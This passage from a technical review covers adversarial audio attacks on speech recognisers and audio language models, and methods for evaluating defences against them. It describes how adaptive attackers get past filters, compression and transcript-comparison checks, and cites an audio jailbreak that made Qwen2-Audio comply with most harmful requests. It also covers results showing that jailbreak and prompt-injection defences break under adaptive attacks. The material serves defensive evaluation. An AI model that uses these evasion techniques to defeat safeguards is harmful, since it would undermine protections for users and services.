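The results at lower settings are based on more data. At 6 dB, where 46 attacks succeeded, the increase over the hidden attacks was 13.42 dB. This is still a large effect, with the added sound at nearly five times the amplitude relative to the speech. At 0 dB, the increase was 5.35 dB, or less than twice the amplitude.

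These ratios are also averages of decibel values calculated separately for each 16-millisecond segment, so a pause between words counts as much as a loud vowel. Noise in a pause gives a very low ratio because there is hardly any speech. An average of −15.62 dB therefore doesn't mean that the noise is six times as strong as the speech throughout the recording.

### Making attacks audible

Dompteur is meant to make any attack that still works clearly audible. It is not meant to prevent every attack, since no filter can block a recording of the command itself without also blocking real commands.

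In the researchers' listening test, 355 participants rated the sound quality of six versions of each speech, music or birdsong recording on a scale from 0 to 100. The versions were the clean original, a deliberately degraded copy, an attack on ordinary Kaldi, and attacks on Dompteur at 0, 6 and 12 dB. The researchers chose the recordings whose attacks at 12 dB had the least noise, which made the test harder for Dompteur. Differences between the versions explained about 76% of the variation in ratings.

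The 76% partly reflects the design of the test, which included the clean original and a degraded copy that people should rate best and worst whatever they think of the attacks. More importantly, the participants compared each attack directly with the clean recording. Somebody at home hears a sound once, with nothing to compare it with, while thinking about something else. The test shows that people can hear the added noise, but not that they would notice it in ordinary use or suspect an attack.

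Yakura and Sakuma's listening test was closer to ordinary use, because they played each of their six musical recordings to 25 people without a clean version for comparison. Between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal, depending on the recording, but nobody heard the hidden phrase. Some compared the sound to a bad phone connection. Even when given a list of eight phrases, no more than 8% picked the right one, and most said they weren't sure. Attacks on Dompteur at its strict settings are probably much easier to notice, but a person who hears loud noise may not realise that it contains a command.

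Eisenhofer and colleagues ultimately want to force the attacker to change the recording so much that people hear the attacker's sentence. Dompteur doesn't achieve this, and they leave it as an open problem. If a defense did, an attack would give a listener as much warning as somebody shouting at the assistant.

Audible noise in a manipulated recording would help only if someone were there to hear it. It gives no protection to a voice assistant in an empty house or to a service that automatically transcribes uploaded recordings. It is more useful on a phone in its owner's hand, but the owner needs time to react, since a lock can open before anyone works out what the noise was. If the assistant asks for confirmation aloud and waits for an answer, a person in the room has a chance to refuse.

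### Low-pass filters in front of Whisper

Most of the more recent low-pass tests again assume an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested an attack that makes Whisper return an empty transcript. The attacker plays a 0.64-second sound before the speech, and Whisper behaves as if the recording had already ended. The same sound works on many recordings. Wong and Shen put a fifth-order Butterworth filter in front of the smallest English version of Whisper and tried several cut-offs.

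| Cut-off frequency | Empty transcripts under attack | Word error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% |
| 7,500 Hz | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 7,250 Hz | 55% | 78.6% |
| 7,000 Hz | 35% | 79.5% |
| 6,500 Hz | 37% | 71.7% |
| 6,000 Hz | 55.5% | 79.0% |
| 5,500 Hz | 68.5% | 84.6% |
| 5,000 Hz | 55% | 78.6% |

The best cut-off frequencies prevented nearly two thirds of the empty transcripts. A filter with a 7,000 Hz cut-off reduces sounds below 6,000 Hz by less than 1 dB, so the attack must have been very sensitive to changes at the top of the frequency range.

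Wong and Shen suggest that the attack's strength may be linked to frequencies between 6,500 and 7,000 Hz. But a 5,000 Hz cut-off, which weakens those frequencies even more, gave less protection. If the filter worked only by removing the harmful part of the sound, lowering the cut-off should never help the attacker. The filter may instead have disturbed a finely tuned sound in ways that are hard to predict. Wong and Shen tested only one trained sound, so a different sound might have a different best cut-off, and they ran most experiments only once.

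The filter hardly changed the word error rate on untouched speech, which stayed between 56% and 57%. This is weak evidence that the filter is harmless, because a recogniser that makes more than one error for every two words has little accuracy left to lose. Unlike the attacker in the Dompteur experiments, the attacker here also didn't take the filter into account when preparing the sound.

Some attacks get through low-pass filters without such preparation. *PhantomSound* (2023) describes an attack that inserts very short speech sounds into a recording. Low-pass filtering barely changed its success rate against four commercial speech recognition services. This is unsurprising because a filter designed to preserve speech should also preserve these sounds.

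### Attacks on audio language models

Besides causing false transcripts, an attacker may want to make a language model that accepts audio answer a request it would normally refuse. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, studied such an attack on Qwen2-Audio, using 520 harmful requests. The model complied with about 1% of the requests when the recordings were unaltered and 77% when they were attacked.

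The researchers then removed parts of the added sound to see which frequencies the attack needed. Removing one of eight bands reduced the success rate from 77% to 5%. When they instead divided the added sound into eight bands of equal energy, removing any one of them left a success rate of only 7% to 16%. The finished attack was therefore fragile in every band, so the first result is not strong evidence that a filter should target one band in particular.

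An attacker who designs the added sound around the restriction can do much better. In a small trial with 20 requests, the researchers recalculated the sound using only about half of the spectrogram's cells, chosen at random, and the average success rate was 86%. When they confined it to one or two of the eight bands, the rate was between 0% and 40%.

This fits the Dompteur results, in which a knowledgeable attacker coped with moderate frequency limits but struggled with tight ones. But it isn't a direct test of a frequency limit, because the randomly chosen cells were scattered across all frequencies, while a low-pass filter would remove the upper frequencies completely. The researchers also edited the added sound separately from the speech. A defender has only the mixture, so a real filter would remove part of the speech as well.

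Shifting the recording disrupted the attack in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) until the researchers adapted it by including such shifts in its preparation. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), which describes a denial-of-service attack on speech language models, warns that attackers could prepare for filtering and resampling in the same way.

In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) got past a band filter with an attack they hadn't designed to evade it. The attack targets the component that turns sound into units a language model can process. It makes transcripts wrong but isn't designed to produce any particular text. They calculated the added sound on several publicly available speech models at once, and it also worked on systems whose internals they hadn't used.

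On VibeVoice-ASR, a recent recogniser, the attack raised the word error rate on English speech from 1.4% to 103.9%, and a band filter reduced it only to 71.1%. The attack hides the added sound where the speech is strongest, because people are least likely to notice it there. Much of the added sound therefore passes through any filter that preserves the speech.

The filter also raised the word error rate from 3.9% to 20.3% on speech with a little random noise and no attack, so part of the 71.1% may come from the filter. Retraining the recogniser on filtered speech would probably reduce that part, as it did with Kaldi, but wouldn't necessarily weaken the attack.

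A lower cut-off can matter as much as an upper one. In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added sound between 5 and 20 Hz, below the normal range of human hearing, to recordings for six audio language models. In the worst case, a model's accuracy at recognising emotions in speech fell from 75% to 8%. On a scale from 1 to 7, listeners rated the audibility of the attacked recordings at 1.33 on average, compared with 1.17 for clean ones. The researchers simulated the sound reaching the microphone and did not play it through the air, so it is uncertain how well the attack would work in a real room.

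A band-pass filter that starts at 80 Hz or higher should remove this sound. But in the researchers' tests, suppressing low frequencies restored less accuracy than their own defence, which asks the user to repeat a suspicious recording. With a clean second recording, that defence raised average accuracy from 28.5% to 46.1%.

Clipping may explain the filter's weaker result. If the low-frequency sound is strong enough, it pushes the signal past the largest value the recording can hold, and the speech at those moments is lost. Filtering the recording afterwards can't bring it back. To prevent clipping in a real device, the filter would have to remove the low frequencies before the signal reaches the converter.

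## Resampling, compression and comparison of transcripts as further input checks

Rajaratnam and colleagues flagged a recording if band-pass filtering changed the command word that the model recognised. Other processing, such as resampling or compression, can serve the same purpose. Whole transcripts give the developer more to compare than single command words, because they can differ slightly or completely.

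### How WaveGuard compares transcripts

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, describe a check of this kind that works with any speech recogniser and needs no retraining:

1. The recogniser transcribes the recording as it arrived.
2. Software makes a transformed copy of the recording, and the recogniser transcribes the copy too.
3. Software counts the characters it would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn one transcript into the other, and divides by the length of the longer one. The result is the character error rate.
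4. If the rate exceeds a threshold, the software flags the recording as an attack.

Suppose an attacked recording of "play the Beatles" is transcribed as "unlock the front door", and the copy is transcribed as "play the beetles". Nearly every character differs, so the software flags the recording. But if the attacker starts from a recording of "lock the front door", the two transcripts may differ by only two characters out of 21, or 9.5%. An ordinary recording with slight background noise could easily reach that rate. As with training labels, it is therefore better to compare the words that determine the action.

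Hussain and colleagues tested five transforms:

- Filtering finds the recording's typical frequency, then turns down everything above 1.5 times that frequency and everything below a tenth of it.
- Resampling lowers the rate from 16,000 to 6,000 samples per second and raises it again, so the copy keeps speech only up to about 3,000 Hz.
- Quantisation rounds each measurement to one of 64 levels.
- Mel inversion reduces the recording to the energies in 80 mel bands and reconstructs a sound from those alone.
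- Linear predictive coding describes the shape of the speaker's vocal tract in each 25-millisecond stretch with 20 numbers, then passes random noise through that shape to produce speech again.

Comparing transcripts of the original and filtered audio can reveal an attack even if filtering doesn't restore what the speaker said. In one attack, DeepSpeech transcribed "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about" as "browse to evil dot com". After filtering, the transcript was "srown to withe cot gom", which is useless but differs enough from the first transcript to expose the attack.

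Making the filtered copy took 0.035 seconds on average, compared with 2.54 seconds for DeepSpeech to transcribe a recording. Most of the added computing work comes from the second transcription, which doubles the work even if both transcriptions run at the same time.

### The same check against two kinds of attacker

The researchers first used four published attacks that weren't designed to evade the check, with 100 ordinary recordings and 100 attacked versions for each. They then built an adaptive attack on DeepSpeech that accounted for each transform. Half the recordings in each test were attacks, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table also gives the AUC against the adaptive attack (how reliably the detector ranks attacks as more suspicious than ordinary recordings, where guessing gives 0.5). The last column compares the peak of the adaptive attack's added sound with the peak of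 the speech, so a figure closer to zero means a louder attack.

| Transform | Accuracy, unaware attackers | Accuracy, adaptive attacker | AUC, adaptive attacker | Level of added sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 86–100% | 50% | 0.45 | −44.1 dB |
| Quantisation | 88–99% | 50% | 0.11 | −36.7 dB |
| Resampling | 88–100% | 50% | 0.31 | −32.7 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 83–100% | 86% | 0.94 | −29.4 dB |
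| Mel inversion | 92–100% | 95.5% | 0.97 | −29.4 dB |

Against attackers unaware of the defense, filtering did about as well as any other method. The 86% accuracy comes from an attack that adds the same sound to every recording and only garbles the transcript. This attack is harder to detect because the original transcript is already close to what the speaker said. On the three attacks that insert a chosen phrase, filtering was at least 99.5% accurate. These accuracies count ordinary and attacked recordings together, so they aren't the share of attacks caught.

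The adaptive attacker defeated the filter with added sound only about 15% higher in amplitude than the −45.3 dB used when there was no defence. Both levels are far below −31 dB, which is roughly the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking.

An AUC below 0.5 means that the attacked recordings looked less suspicious than the ordinary ones. The attacker had made the two transcripts match, while ordinary recordings still lost an occasional letter when DeepSpeech transcribed the filtered copy. Flagging recordings whose transcripts match too well would also flag clear speech, which produces identical transcripts.

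Mel inversion and linear predictive coding were much harder to defeat. At the first volume limit, the recogniser never transcribed the transformed copy as the attacker's chosen phrase. Trying to get the phrase from both versions also weakened the attack on the untouched recording, where it succeeded 34% of the time with mel inversion and 43% with linear predictive coding. When the researchers doubled the limit, the AUC fell to 0.92 for mel inversion and 0.77 for linear predictive coding. They defeated mel inversion, with an AUC of 0.48, at −15.1 dB. The added sound then had about 30 times the amplitude needed against an undefended recogniser, and anyone in the room would probably have heard it.

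These two transforms probably work better because they discard more of the recording. A filter leaves most of the recording unchanged, including most of the attacker's sound. Mel inversion keeps only 80 numbers per frame and estimates the rest, so the attacker has to change those numbers, and therefore the speech itself. But this evidence comes from one old recogniser, 100 recordings and an attack built by the defence's designers, and a better attack could lower the 0.97.

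The threshold also has to keep false alarms very rare, because real commands far outnumber attacks. With a threshold that produced no false alarms, WaveGuard still caught nearly all attacks from two of the three phrase-inserting methods. But the test used only 100 ordinary recordings, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, someone who gives 30 commands a day could expect a refusal almost every day.

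### How an attacker gets through a transform

To make an adversarial example, an attacker usually computes a gradient. For each measurement in the recording, the gradient shows whether raising it slightly would bring the model's output closer to the chosen text. The attacker adjusts the measurements accordingly and repeats the process. To get past WaveGuard, the attacker needs the model to transcribe both the recording and its transformed copy as the chosen text, and so reduces the sum of the errors on the two.

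Some transforms seem to block this because they have no usable gradient. With quantisation, a slight change to a measurement usually doesn't move it to a different one of the 64 levels, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

An attacker can easily get around this by running the real transform to see the model's output, then using a smooth approximation of the transform to decide which way to adjust the recording. For quantisation, the simplest approximation is to assume the transform does nothing. This isn't exact, but it is right on average because a larger measurement gives the same or a higher level. In Hussain and colleagues' tests, this was enough to defeat quantisation and filtering with little added sound.

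The same shortcut, treating the transform as if it did nothing, failed against mel inversion and linear predictive coding because both change the recording too much. The researchers had to write differentiable versions of the two transforms, and the AUCs in the table come from this stronger attack. The shortcut alone would have made both transforms look more effective than they are.

An attacker facing a random transform can average the gradients over many random versions, and could do the same with the random noise that Liu and colleagues add to training images. The attack sound then generally has to be louder, so randomness can make the attack harder without making it impossible.

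Comparing parts of a recording is no safer than comparing transformed copies. Hussain and colleagues describe an earlier defence that transcribed the opening of a recording separately and compared the result with the opening of the full transcript. Another team fooled this defence every time by including openings of several lengths in the attack's calculations.

### Compression in front of audio language models

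Lossy compression is a candidate for an input check because formats such as MP3, AAC and Opus discard detail that people are unlikely to notice, and quiet adversarial sounds consist largely of such detail. Many recordings are compressed anyway, since internet calls and voice messages commonly use Opus and streaming services convert uploads to MP3 or AAC.

In July 2025, *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* reported encouraging results. The researchers had prepared a sound that made the language model Qwen2-Audio respond as if somebody had said "Hey Qwen". They tested both the original file and an iPhone recording of it playing through a laptop speaker, and applied three kinds of processing that they hadn't allowed for when making the sound.

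| Processing | Success rate, original file | Success rate, iPhone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate changed by 20% either way | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate cut by 40% or more | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction, full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Noise reduction, 75% strength or less | 100% | 100% |
| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

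EnCodec is a neural codec, in which one network turns the sound into a compact series of numbers and another reconstructs the sound from them. It was the most reliable of the three defences and failed only at its highest quality setting. The attack was more fragile in the iPhone recording than in the original file, probably because playback and recording had already damaged it.

The evidence is thin, however. All the percentages come from one sound and one phrase, with ten runs of the model each time. They measure how reliably that sound worked, not how many different attacks EnCodec would stop. The tests also don't measure how EnCodec affects ordinary commands. The researchers warn that an attacker who knew about the processing could prepare for it. MP3 compression also weakened the denial-of-service attack in *Never Stop Speaking*, but that test didn't include an adaptive attacker either.

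### An attack prepared for compression

Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) tested such an attacker less than a year later in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*. Their attack, CodecAttack, adjusts the compact series of numbers inside a neural codec rather than the recording's measurements directly. The codec then turns the result back into sound. They also include Opus compression at several quality levels when preparing the attack.

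In the main test, the attacker hid a command in 50 recordings of routine banking requests. An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer contained the attacker's exact wording, such as a confirmation of a transfer. The attacker prepared the attack without using MP3 or AAC compression. The ranges in the table cover bitrates from 64 to 192 kilobits per second.

| Model | No compression | Opus | MP3 | AAC |
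|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 88% | 80–88% | 74–90% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82% | 76–82% | 80–82% | 54–66% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 44% | 40–48% | 24–44% | 0% |

Moderate compression with Opus or MP3 hardly protected the first two models. The paper's headline attack success rate of 85.5% through Opus matches the average for Qwen2-Audio alone, so it overstates the danger to Audio Flamingo 3. Heavier Opus compression, at 16 kilobits per second, cut the success rate to 10% on Qwen2-Audio and 36% on Qwen2.5-Omni. Compression this heavy might also make ordinary speech harder to recognise, as GSM coding did in K J Pavan and colleagues' tests.

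A codec has to preserve speech, so it uses most of its capacity for the frequencies where speech is strongest. CodecAttack put 88.4% of its added energy below 4,000 Hz, where the codecs preserve sound best. Most of this placement comes from the neural codec itself. When the researchers changed its internal numbers at random, over 90% of the resulting energy also fell below 4,000 Hz. An attacker can use whatever a filter is built to preserve, so a 4,000 Hz low-pass filter would leave about 88% of the attack's added energy in place.

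For comparison, Roh and colleagues built a conventional attack that adjusts the waveform directly. It was prepared for Opus in the same way and had about the same volume, but only 70.1% of its energy was below 4,000 Hz. Its success rate on Qwen2-Audio never exceeded 26%. Opus distorted the two attacks about equally within any given frequency range. They conclude that the conventional attack failed because it put too much energy into frequencies that codecs discard.

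That explanation is probably incomplete. If compression were the main problem, the conventional attack should have improved as compression became milder. Its success rate barely changed, from 24% at 64 kilobits per second to 26% at 192, so it may have been a weaker attack overall. Preparation also matters more than the paper's emphasis on frequencies suggests. In a test with music at 32 kilobits per second and below, CodecAttack succeeded up to 60% of the time when its preparation included Opus and 0% when it did not.

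CodecAttack also has practical limits. The attacker needs full access to the model's parameters, and a sound made for one model didn't work on the other two. The model received the recordings as files, not as sound played through the air. The added sound was loud, about half the amplitude of the speech, although the words remained mostly intelligible. In a trial with three pieces of music, the attack was reliable for commands of up to eight words and failed at 32.

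AAC is the exception among the three formats. Roh and colleagues attribute this to how AAC treats frequencies between about 1,000 and 2,500 Hz, where the neural codec places much of its output. AAC worked against commands hidden in speech on two of the models, but this success may not last because the attacker hadn't prepared for AAC. AAC was much less effective when the attacker hid the command in music, because strong bass led it to keep more of the added sound.

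On Qwen2-Audio, the attack worked 88% of the time without compression and 2% after AAC, so applying WaveGuard's method to the model's answers before and after compression might reveal most of these attacks. Roh and colleagues didn't try this. Comparing answers would be harder than comparing transcripts, since a language model can word its answer differently each time, and an attacker who knew about the check would include AAC when preparing the audio. The researchers suggest reconstructing the sound with a different neural codec, processing it at random, or training models on attacks of this kind, but they tested none of these defenses.

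### Checks for speaker recognition

A bank's voice check scores how closely a caller's voice matches the customer's, and an attacker adds sound to raise that score. The check produces no transcript to compare, but a developer can still resample or compress the recording and measure how much the score changes.

*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compared input transforms and defensive training on speaker recognition. The researchers tested adaptive and non-adaptive attacks under the same settings, so readers can separate the effect of the attacker's knowledge from other differences. They also released their test software as SpeakerGuard.

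In *FraudWhistler*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 15 kinds of processing and measured how much more each one changed an attacked recording's score than a genuine one's. Scores run from −1 to 1, so a difference of 0.5 is large. A negative difference means the genuine recording's score changed more.

| Processing | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.68 | 0.59 |
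| Quantisation | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Mel inversion | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Dropping random frequencies | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Resampling | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| Fixed high-pass and low-pass filters | 0.18 | −0.16 |

As in WaveGuard, filtering and resampling did worse than no defence against the adaptive attacker, while mel inversion remained effective. Dropping random frequencies worked better than a fixed filter, presumably because the attacker couldn't rely on a range that the defender always keeps. Wang and colleagues rejected mel inversion because it took about 300 times as long as the speaker recogniser. It added less than a quarter to DeepSpeech's running time, so the objection may not apply to transcription.

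The finished detector, FraudWhistler, makes eight altered copies of each recording using six kinds of processing, including added noise and dropped frequencies. A classifier then assesses how unstable the scores are. It is trained only on genuine recordings, so it doesn't need examples of known attacks. The detector flagged 86% to 94% of attacks, depending on the task, compared with 69% to 86% for WaveGuard. The main reported figure of 98.7% is higher because it also includes attacks that would have failed without a defence.

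The check wrongly rejected about 6% of genuine recordings. The researchers say that FraudWhistler adds 1.9% to the running time, but this figure covers only making the copies and judging the scores, not running the speaker recogniser on all eight copies.

The detector's worst published accuracy against an adaptive attacker is 84%, but that figure relies on a human listener. As the attacker makes the added sound louder, the detector catches fewer attacks and people notice more. The detector and the listeners are equally accurate at 84%, and the researchers assume that people would catch the louder attacks. The 31 volunteers knew that some recordings might be attacks, which makes tampering easier to notice. An automated phone line has no listener, so the attacker can keep raising the volume. The attack succeeded about 75% of the time once the signal-to-noise ratio dropped to around 15 dB, where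 the speech still has more than five times the amplitude of the added sound.

### Removing the attacker's sound

A service that rejects every suspicious recording will turn away some customers, so repairing the recording would be better if it worked. In *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to remove added sounds that stop a system from recognising the speaker. Both impostors and people protecting their privacy can use these sounds. The table gives results for male speakers and an attack that calculates a new sound for each recording. The maximum quality score is 4.5.

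| Processing | Equal error rate | Speech quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 1.2% | 4.50 |
| Attacked, no processing | 56.7% | 3.64 |
| Added noise, 25 dB below the speech | 13.0% | 3.16 |
| Quantisation | 18.5% | 3.31 |
| AAC compression | 21.6% | 3.08 |
| Median smoothing | 38.7% | 3.28 |
| Noise remover trained on ordinary noise | 56.6% | 3.65 |

Adding noise was again among the best of the simple methods, but it left the error rate at more than ten times its normal level. Every method that lowered the error rate also made the speech sound worse than the attack had. The ordinary noise remover had no effect, probably because the attacker's sound doesn't resemble the background noise it was trained to remove. None of these attacks was designed to withstand the processing, so an adaptive attacker would presumably do better.

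The researchers then trained two noise removers on pairs of original and attacked recordings. Against the same attack, the better one still left an error rate of 30.7%. Against an attack that generates all its sounds with a single trained network, it reduced the error rate from 18.6% to 1.3%, almost the level of untouched speech. Such a network probably leaves a consistent pattern that a remover can learn, whereas sounds calculated separately for each recording vary more.

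Only removers trained jointly with the attack's generator restored the original recording almost exactly. Joint training could help someone who disguises their own voice and wants to undo it later, but a bank can't expect to train its remover with an impostor's generator.

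## Testing a defence before relying on it

Whoever approves a cleaning or filtering scheme usually sees results from its designers, and such results have often been unreliable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences, although nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own work. The approver therefore needs someone else to test the scheme. Running the cheap checks first makes sense, because a scheme that fails them can be rejected without paying for an outside attacker.

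### Naming the attacker

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) asks designers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without that statement, nobody can disprove the claim that a defence works, because the designer can dismiss any successful attack as one the defence was never meant to stop.

For a filter on the voice assistant, the statement might be that the attacker wants to unlock the door, knows the cut-off frequencies and can play sounds near the microphone, but can't change the training data. For data cleaning, it should give the number of recordings the attacker can upload and whether the attacker chooses their labels. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of attacks on speech recognisers, also distinguish attackers who can supply a file from those who must play the sound through the air, and attackers who need a new sound for each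 recording from those who have one that works on all of them.

The approver should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system. New random numbers for each recording meet both conditions, but a secret cut-off frequency doesn't, because an attacker could narrow it down with test recordings and changing it may mean retraining the recogniser.

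An attack outside a defence's stated limits doesn't refute the designer's claim. For example, if the designer claims only that the defence stops ultrasound, a recording of somebody saying "unlock the front door" doesn't disprove that claim. The recording's success may still be a good reason to reject the defence if attackers are likely to use recordings against the service.

### Accuracy with the defence switched on

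The next step is to measure accuracy on benign inputs with the defence running. Carlini and colleagues point out that any loss of this accuracy may be too much if attacks are rare and do little harm.

The approver should ask for separate error rates for children, speakers with different accents and any other group the service is meant to understand. Suppose children give 5% of the commands, and a filter doubles their error rate from 10% to 20% while leaving the adults' rate at 5%. The overall rate rises only from 5.25% to 5.75%.

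Each group also needs enough recordings. Ten errors in 200 commands is a rate of 5%, but the true rate could be from about 2.4% to 9%. With 100 errors in 2,000 commands, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. Running the same recordings with and without the defence gives a more sensitive comparison, because the tester can count the commands that changed from right to wrong.

If the scheme rejects recordings, the approver should ask for a curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the share of ordinary recordings rejected, across all thresholds. A designer who reports a single threshold may have picked the one that makes the scheme look best.

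### Comparison with no defence and with random removal

An attack should first succeed without the defence. If it doesn't, its failure against the defence proves nothing.

The other comparison is with random removal of the same amount. For data cleaning, this means deleting as many recordings as the scheme does, but at random. For a frequency limit, it means removing an equally large random set of frequencies. A scheme that does no better than random removal isn't finding anything malicious. In the trial by Thebaud and colleagues, spectral signatures stopped no more attacks than random deletion did. When Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches in speaker recognition, dropping random frequencies even worked better than fixed filters.

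The NIST (2025) terminology report by Vassilev and colleagues recommends judging accuracy and protection together. A defence is a bad choice if another is better on both. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of image defences, differentially private training was a bad choice by this standard because it was less accurate than the strict version of dropping isolated samples and let through more attacks. Fitted and random noise was more accurate than dropping samples but stopped fewer attacks, so choosing between them depends on how much accuracy the approver would give up for more protection.

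### Known attacks, and whether the test itself works

Testers should then try the published attacks on the scheme, including crude ones. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages whose real attackers cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating adversarial examples. For a voice assistant, the equivalent might be playing a recording of the owner or making a loud noise over the command.

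Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to attackers who don't know about the defence as the bare minimum. They also warn that an attack can fail because somebody ran it badly. Several signs of this are visible in the results:

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Success falls when the attacker may add more noise | The attack has an error |
| Success rises when the tester doubles the number of search steps | The search stopped too early |
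| An attack with no limit on noise still fails sometimes | The attack has an error |
| An attacker who sees only outputs beats one who knows every parameter | The defence hides the gradient, and the attack hasn't worked around it |
| An adaptive attack does no better than an ordinary one | The attack isn't properly adapted |

The last sign appeared in an image defence that mixes each input with other images. Its designers reported about 63% accuracy under an ordinary attack and 57% under an adaptive one. Tramèr and colleagues thought these figures were too close together, so they built a better attack, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same model's accuracy was 42.5% without the mixing, so the mixing added almost no protection.

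Putting more effort into an attack can be enough to change a test's result. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that combines several image models, starting with the designers' own attack code. The models kept 48% accuracy under that attack. Tripling the attack's step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different search method reduced it to zero.

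*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that a guarantee based on a weak attack may be invalid. It describes AttackBench, which ranks attack implementations on a public leaderboard, so testers can at least start with a strong one. But Carlini and colleagues warn that satisfying their own checklist doesn't prove a defence works, because a useless defence could satisfy every item.

### An attack built by somebody else

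One of the 13 was the speech defence that compares the transcript of a recording's opening with the full transcript. Its designers tried three adaptive attacks, including one very close to the attack that later worked, but had little success. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious of this result because the designers had not limited how much sound the attacks could add, and an attacker without that limit should always be able to succeed eventually, even if only by drowning out the speech.

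The researchers who retested the defence used their own version of the attack, which succeeded every time. For the median recording, the largest change to any measurement rose from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536, so the defence made the attacker's changes only about 1 dB louder. The researchers couldn't find out what had gone wrong in the original test because the defence's designers hadn't released their attack code.

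More recent work on language models gives similar results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks (requests worded to make a model break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of the defences. Against one defence, a fixed set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2%, while an attack that adapted to the defence reached 96%. These defences protect text models, so the percentages don't carry over to frequency limits, but testing only with a fixed set of attacks is a mistake in both cases. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise treats fixed attacks as a useful baseline that misses what an informed attacker would do.

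Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which over 500 participants together found a successful attack for every case in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. An approver should therefore hire a person to attack the scheme rather than rely only on a testing tool.

The tester needs the full design, the trained model and working code. According to Carlini and colleagues, one team that re-tested published defences spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them. Approvers also can't count on outside researchers volunteering to test a defence. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that researchers have broken over 50 published defences with adaptive attacks, but predicts fewer such tests of large models because they cost so much to run. The tester's report should state how much time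 and computing the attack used. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day.

### A curve instead of one figure

To test a filter, the tester should plot the attack success rate against the signal-to-noise ratio and extend the curve until every attack succeeds. A listening test at a few points on the curve shows which of those attacks people would notice. To test data cleaning, the tester should plot the success rate against the number of poisoned samples the attacker inserted, and show how many of them survived cleaning.

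A single figure for a defence's success rate depends heavily on the loudest noise the tester tried. WaveGuard's mel inversion looked nearly perfect at one volume and useless at a higher one. To summarise how loud the noise must be for an attack to succeed, a median over all recordings is better than an average over the successful attacks, provided the tester counts each failure as needing more noise than the loudest attempt.

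When a defence is tested with several attacks on the same recordings, the results need to be combined into one score. If two attacks each succeed on half the recordings, the defence may fail on anywhere from half of them to all of them. Carlini and colleagues therefore count the defence as having failed on a recording if any attack succeeds on it.

As a rule of thumb, if an attack fails in all of n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3/n. Ruling out a success rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 failed attempts, and the result applies only to the kind of attack tested.

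### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 10 million commands a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary commands. It therefore catches 99 attacks and flags about 50,000 ordinary commands, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of commands that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Catching the last attack as well would leave the result at 0.2%. Only a lower false-alarm rate makes much difference:

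| False-alarm rate | Ordinary commands flagged per day | Share of alarms that are real | Test commands with no false alarm needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 0.2% | 600 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.9% | 6,000 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 50% | 300,000 |

The last column uses the same 3/n rule. A test with 100 ordinary recordings, like WaveGuard's, can't confirm any of these rates.

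At the 0.5% rate, listening to each flagged command for ten seconds would take 139 hours a day. Rejecting them all would be less work, but a person who gives 30 commands a day would be wrongly refused about once a week. A better use of the detector is to ignore alarms on harmless commands and ask for confirmation on risky ones. If 2% of commands open locks or move money, and false alarms are as common among these as among other commands, about 1,000 customers a day would have to confirm a genuine command.

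Real figures can be somewhat better than those in the example. In the phishing case that NIST describes, the detector passed 4,600 uncertain samples to human analysts, and researchers identified 100 of them as adversarial. That is about 2%, ten times the share in the example, but the analysts still had to review 46 samples for each attack.

### Why two filters don't multiply

Two filters that each stop 90% of attacks let only 1% through both if their misses are unrelated, but they rarely are. If each misses a share m of attacks and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that passes both is

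m² + ρm(1 − m).

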